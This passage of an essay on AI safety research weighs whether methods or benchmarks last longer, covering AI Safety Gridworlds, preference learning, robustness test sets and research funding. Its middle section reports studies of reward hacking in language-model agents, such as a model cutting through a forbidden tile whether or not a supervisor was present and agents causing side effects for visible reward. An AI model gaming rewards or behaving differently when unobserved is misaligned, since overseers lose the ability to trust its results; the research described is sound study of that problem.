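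Two leading learning algorithms of the time did poorly in the environments built by Leike and colleagues. The researchers pointed to what MNIST and ImageNet had done for supervised learning, and hoped that later versions of the environments could become a test suite for the safety of different agents.

Researchers have kept using the environments, mostly in scattered projects that adapt them differently. *Parenting* (2019) used similar problems to test a way of training agents with human input. *Evaluating LLM Agent Adherence to Hierarchical Safety Principles* (2025) extended the framework to conflicts between a task and a safety rule. *DoppelVet*, a paper on agents that modify themselves, cited the framework in November 2026. This record is modest compared with that of preference learning, but few benchmarks from 2017 have any use in testing language models.

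The most thorough revival is *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026), which presented the grids to language models as text. Çağatan and Zhao returned to such an old test because people mostly discover reward hacking in large commercial models after the fact, and outsiders cannot retrain those models to study it. Experiments in small worlds are inexpensive and repeatable. In the absent-supervisor world, GPT-5-mini averaged 28.1 points of visible reward but only 13.4 of hidden reward, because it took a shortcut through a forbidden tile whether or not the supervisor was there. When they trained smaller models by reinforcement learning on the visible reward, the gap between the two scores widened.

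In one case, the hidden score was misleading. A Qwen model scored 41.3 on the interruption problem, about the highest possible, but its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the interruption tile for an object to collect. It walked in, was shut down, and concluded that it had picked the object up. The hidden score rewards an agent that does not avoid interruption, and the designers had not anticipated one that misunderstood the map. The prompts also withheld the goal, partly to stop models from recognising the test. On a racing problem, telling a second Qwen model to complete laps raised its hidden score from −9.1 to 22.0. Some of what looked like reward hacking was therefore probably confusion about the task.

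The distinction between visible and hidden reward is now also used outside the grid worlds. Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, used five of the old worlds and built the same conflicts into office tasks such as moving a database or reviewing compliance. In the side-effects world, Claude Sonnet 4.6 typically scored 45 visible and 35 hidden points when it could reflect only on its visible reward. When it also received a bare warning after each dangerous step, it took a detour and scored 43 on both.

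Gallego concludes that reflecting on reward alone encourages reward hacking. The side-effects result is consistent with this. On the racing problem, however, Claude's typical visible reward also fell, from 10 to −5, which looks more like a bad strategy than a successful hack. Using two scores helps distinguish the two. As with robustness, the measurement rule has been easier to adapt than the particular test.

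### Benchmarks as a filter, and what hindsight hides

Evaluations may also seem to last longer than methods because they determine which methods get the chance to last. Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that a field organised around benchmarks discards ideas whose value is not yet measurable. They borrow the term "exaptation" from biology, where it means that a trait evolved for one function and later became important for another. For example, small bones in the jaws of early mammals' ancestors became part of the middle ear. Research ideas can change function in the same way, but only if someone preserves them until then.

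One example is backpropagation, the procedure by which neural networks learn from their errors. Its mathematical core appeared in a 1970 master's thesis on rounding errors, which did not mention neural networks. Another example is the long short-term memory network, published in 1997. It attracted little attention while researchers preferred support vector machines, but later powered voice assistants.

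Preference learning fits this account to some extent. Christiano and colleagues wanted their method to do nearly as well as agents trained on the true game score, and it beat those agents on only some tasks. Atari scores alone would have made the method look slightly worse than training on the true score. Its value lay in tasks that have no score, such as conversation.

*The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) warned that the choice of tasks can favour some types of model and hold back others. Invariant risk minimization may be an example from robustness research, if Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues are right that the standard datasets could not reveal its strength.

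Lotfi and colleagues concede that nobody can observe an idea that was abandoned too early, and all the examples above eventually succeeded. They compare the problem to conservation, where people protect many species without knowing which will matter. They also cite evidence that the range of topics in AI research has stopped widening, but acknowledge that other causes, including the cost of computing, could explain it. They discuss the objection that preference learning succeeded because people could evaluate it, and reply that they oppose using unvalidated metrics to decide which ideas survive, not measurement itself.

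One less flattering reason test sets appear successful is that they collect citations easily. According to *AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024), a dataset often becomes a standard by accident. One team picks it because it is available, the team's model becomes well known, and later teams must use the same data to compare their own models with it.

An early example dates from the 1960s, when W. H. Highleyman of Bell Labs offered to mail other researchers a set of 1,800 handwritten characters on punch cards. Highleyman called it a "temporary standard" and warned that it was incomplete, but it was still valuable. One method with a reported accuracy of 78.4% reached only 19.6% on the shared characters. Another researcher, Bledsoe, trained on the writing of forty people and tested on the writing of the other ten, which is probably the first documented split between training and test data. Separating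 training and test data is still basic practice, long after punch cards became obsolete.

Old methods can also continue to be cited because researchers use them as baselines for new ones. CORAL, for example, still appears in comparisons where other methods outperform it. Citation counts therefore exaggerate how well both methods and test sets have survived, though probably more for test sets, because every paper that uses one has to cite it.

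Hindsight adds a further bias, since people who ask which robustness test sets lasted tend to think of the famous ones. Suppose the field produced 100 training methods, of which 5 are still useful, and 10 well-known test sets, of which 3 are. The survival rates are 5% and 30%. But if there were another 50 test sets that everyone has forgotten, the second rate is

$$\frac{3}{60} = 5\%,$$

and the difference vanishes. These numbers are invented, and the real ones are hard to get. For methods, DomainBed comes close to a fair sample, because Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose their fourteen algorithms before knowing how each would do. A fair comparison would need a similar list of test sets, including those that nobody downloads any more. The two projects from 2017 have the same weakness, since both are well known.

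### Something to select from

Methods and evaluations get part of their value from each other, though all these explanations treat them as rivals. Lotfi and colleagues observe that the deep learning boom needed benchmarks to select ideas and also "something to select from". Negative results also require something to test. Taori and colleagues' verdict on robustness interventions, for instance, depended on other people having built the 86 models they tested.

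In a toy model, a field has ten units of effort, each enough to develop one method or one test, and it learns something each time it runs one method on one test. With $m$ methods and $10 - m$ tests, it can make $m(10-m)$ comparisons. An even split gives 25 comparisons, a nine-to-one split gives 9, and putting everything into tests gives none.

Safety researchers do not have to build both the tests and the models being tested. OpenAI built CLIP for reasons other than safety research, and it became the most informative model ever evaluated on the robustness test sets. Safety researchers can concentrate on testing when commercial developers already have a motive to build better models. Without that motive, the only models available to compare may be ordinary ones that all fail the test. In 2017, for example, there was no commercial demand for an agent that left boxes in reversible positions,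 so a benchmark for side effects had few serious attempts to compare.

### Dividing effort between methods and evaluations

Someone who has to divide a budget would draw different conclusions from each explanation.

| If outputs last because… | Methods to support | Evaluations to support |
|---|---|---|
| they need few assumptions | those that ask little of the model | general rules before fixed test sets |
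| rankings replicate | those that win after equal preparation | comparisons, with scores expected to expire |
| benchmarks filter out latent value | some that currently score badly | several kinds, with different criteria |
| datasets attract citations | no particular change | those that have changed a decision |
| hindsight selects the famous ones | no change on this evidence | no change on this evidence |
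| methods and tests need each other | whichever side is scarce | whichever side is scarce |

The advice conflicts most over methods that do poorly on benchmarks. The DomainBed results showed in July 2020 that CORAL barely beat plain training. Because CORAL also needs labelled domains, a funder who counted assumptions would have had reason to stop funding it. Lotfi and colleagues would give such work limited time, provided it met some other standard, such as rigour or novelty. If methods and tests depend on each other, it makes sense to keep CORAL as a comparison without paying anyone to improve it, which is cheap and roughly what happened.

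Evaluators still need absolute scores, even if only rankings last. A company deciding whether to release a model needs to know how often it fails, because the safest of five models may still be too unsafe to release. For such decisions, testers have to keep writing new questions and scenarios, as the makers of LAION-C had to find new distortions. A budget that favours durable outputs would underfund this work.

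Funders can also undervalue methods if they judge them by how long they last. New York needed horse manure cleared from its streets in the 1890s, even though motor vehicles would later replace horses. Similarly, a method that makes current models safer for three years and then becomes obsolete may prevent more harm than a measurement rule that lasts thirty years, particularly if those models are already widely used.

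Even choosing between the two 2017 projects, preference learning and Gridworlds, would have been hard. Leike, Martic and Legg worked on both. Counting assumptions favoured preference learning, which turned out to be the right choice, but someone impressed by ImageNet's influence could reasonably have funded the Gridworlds benchmark instead.
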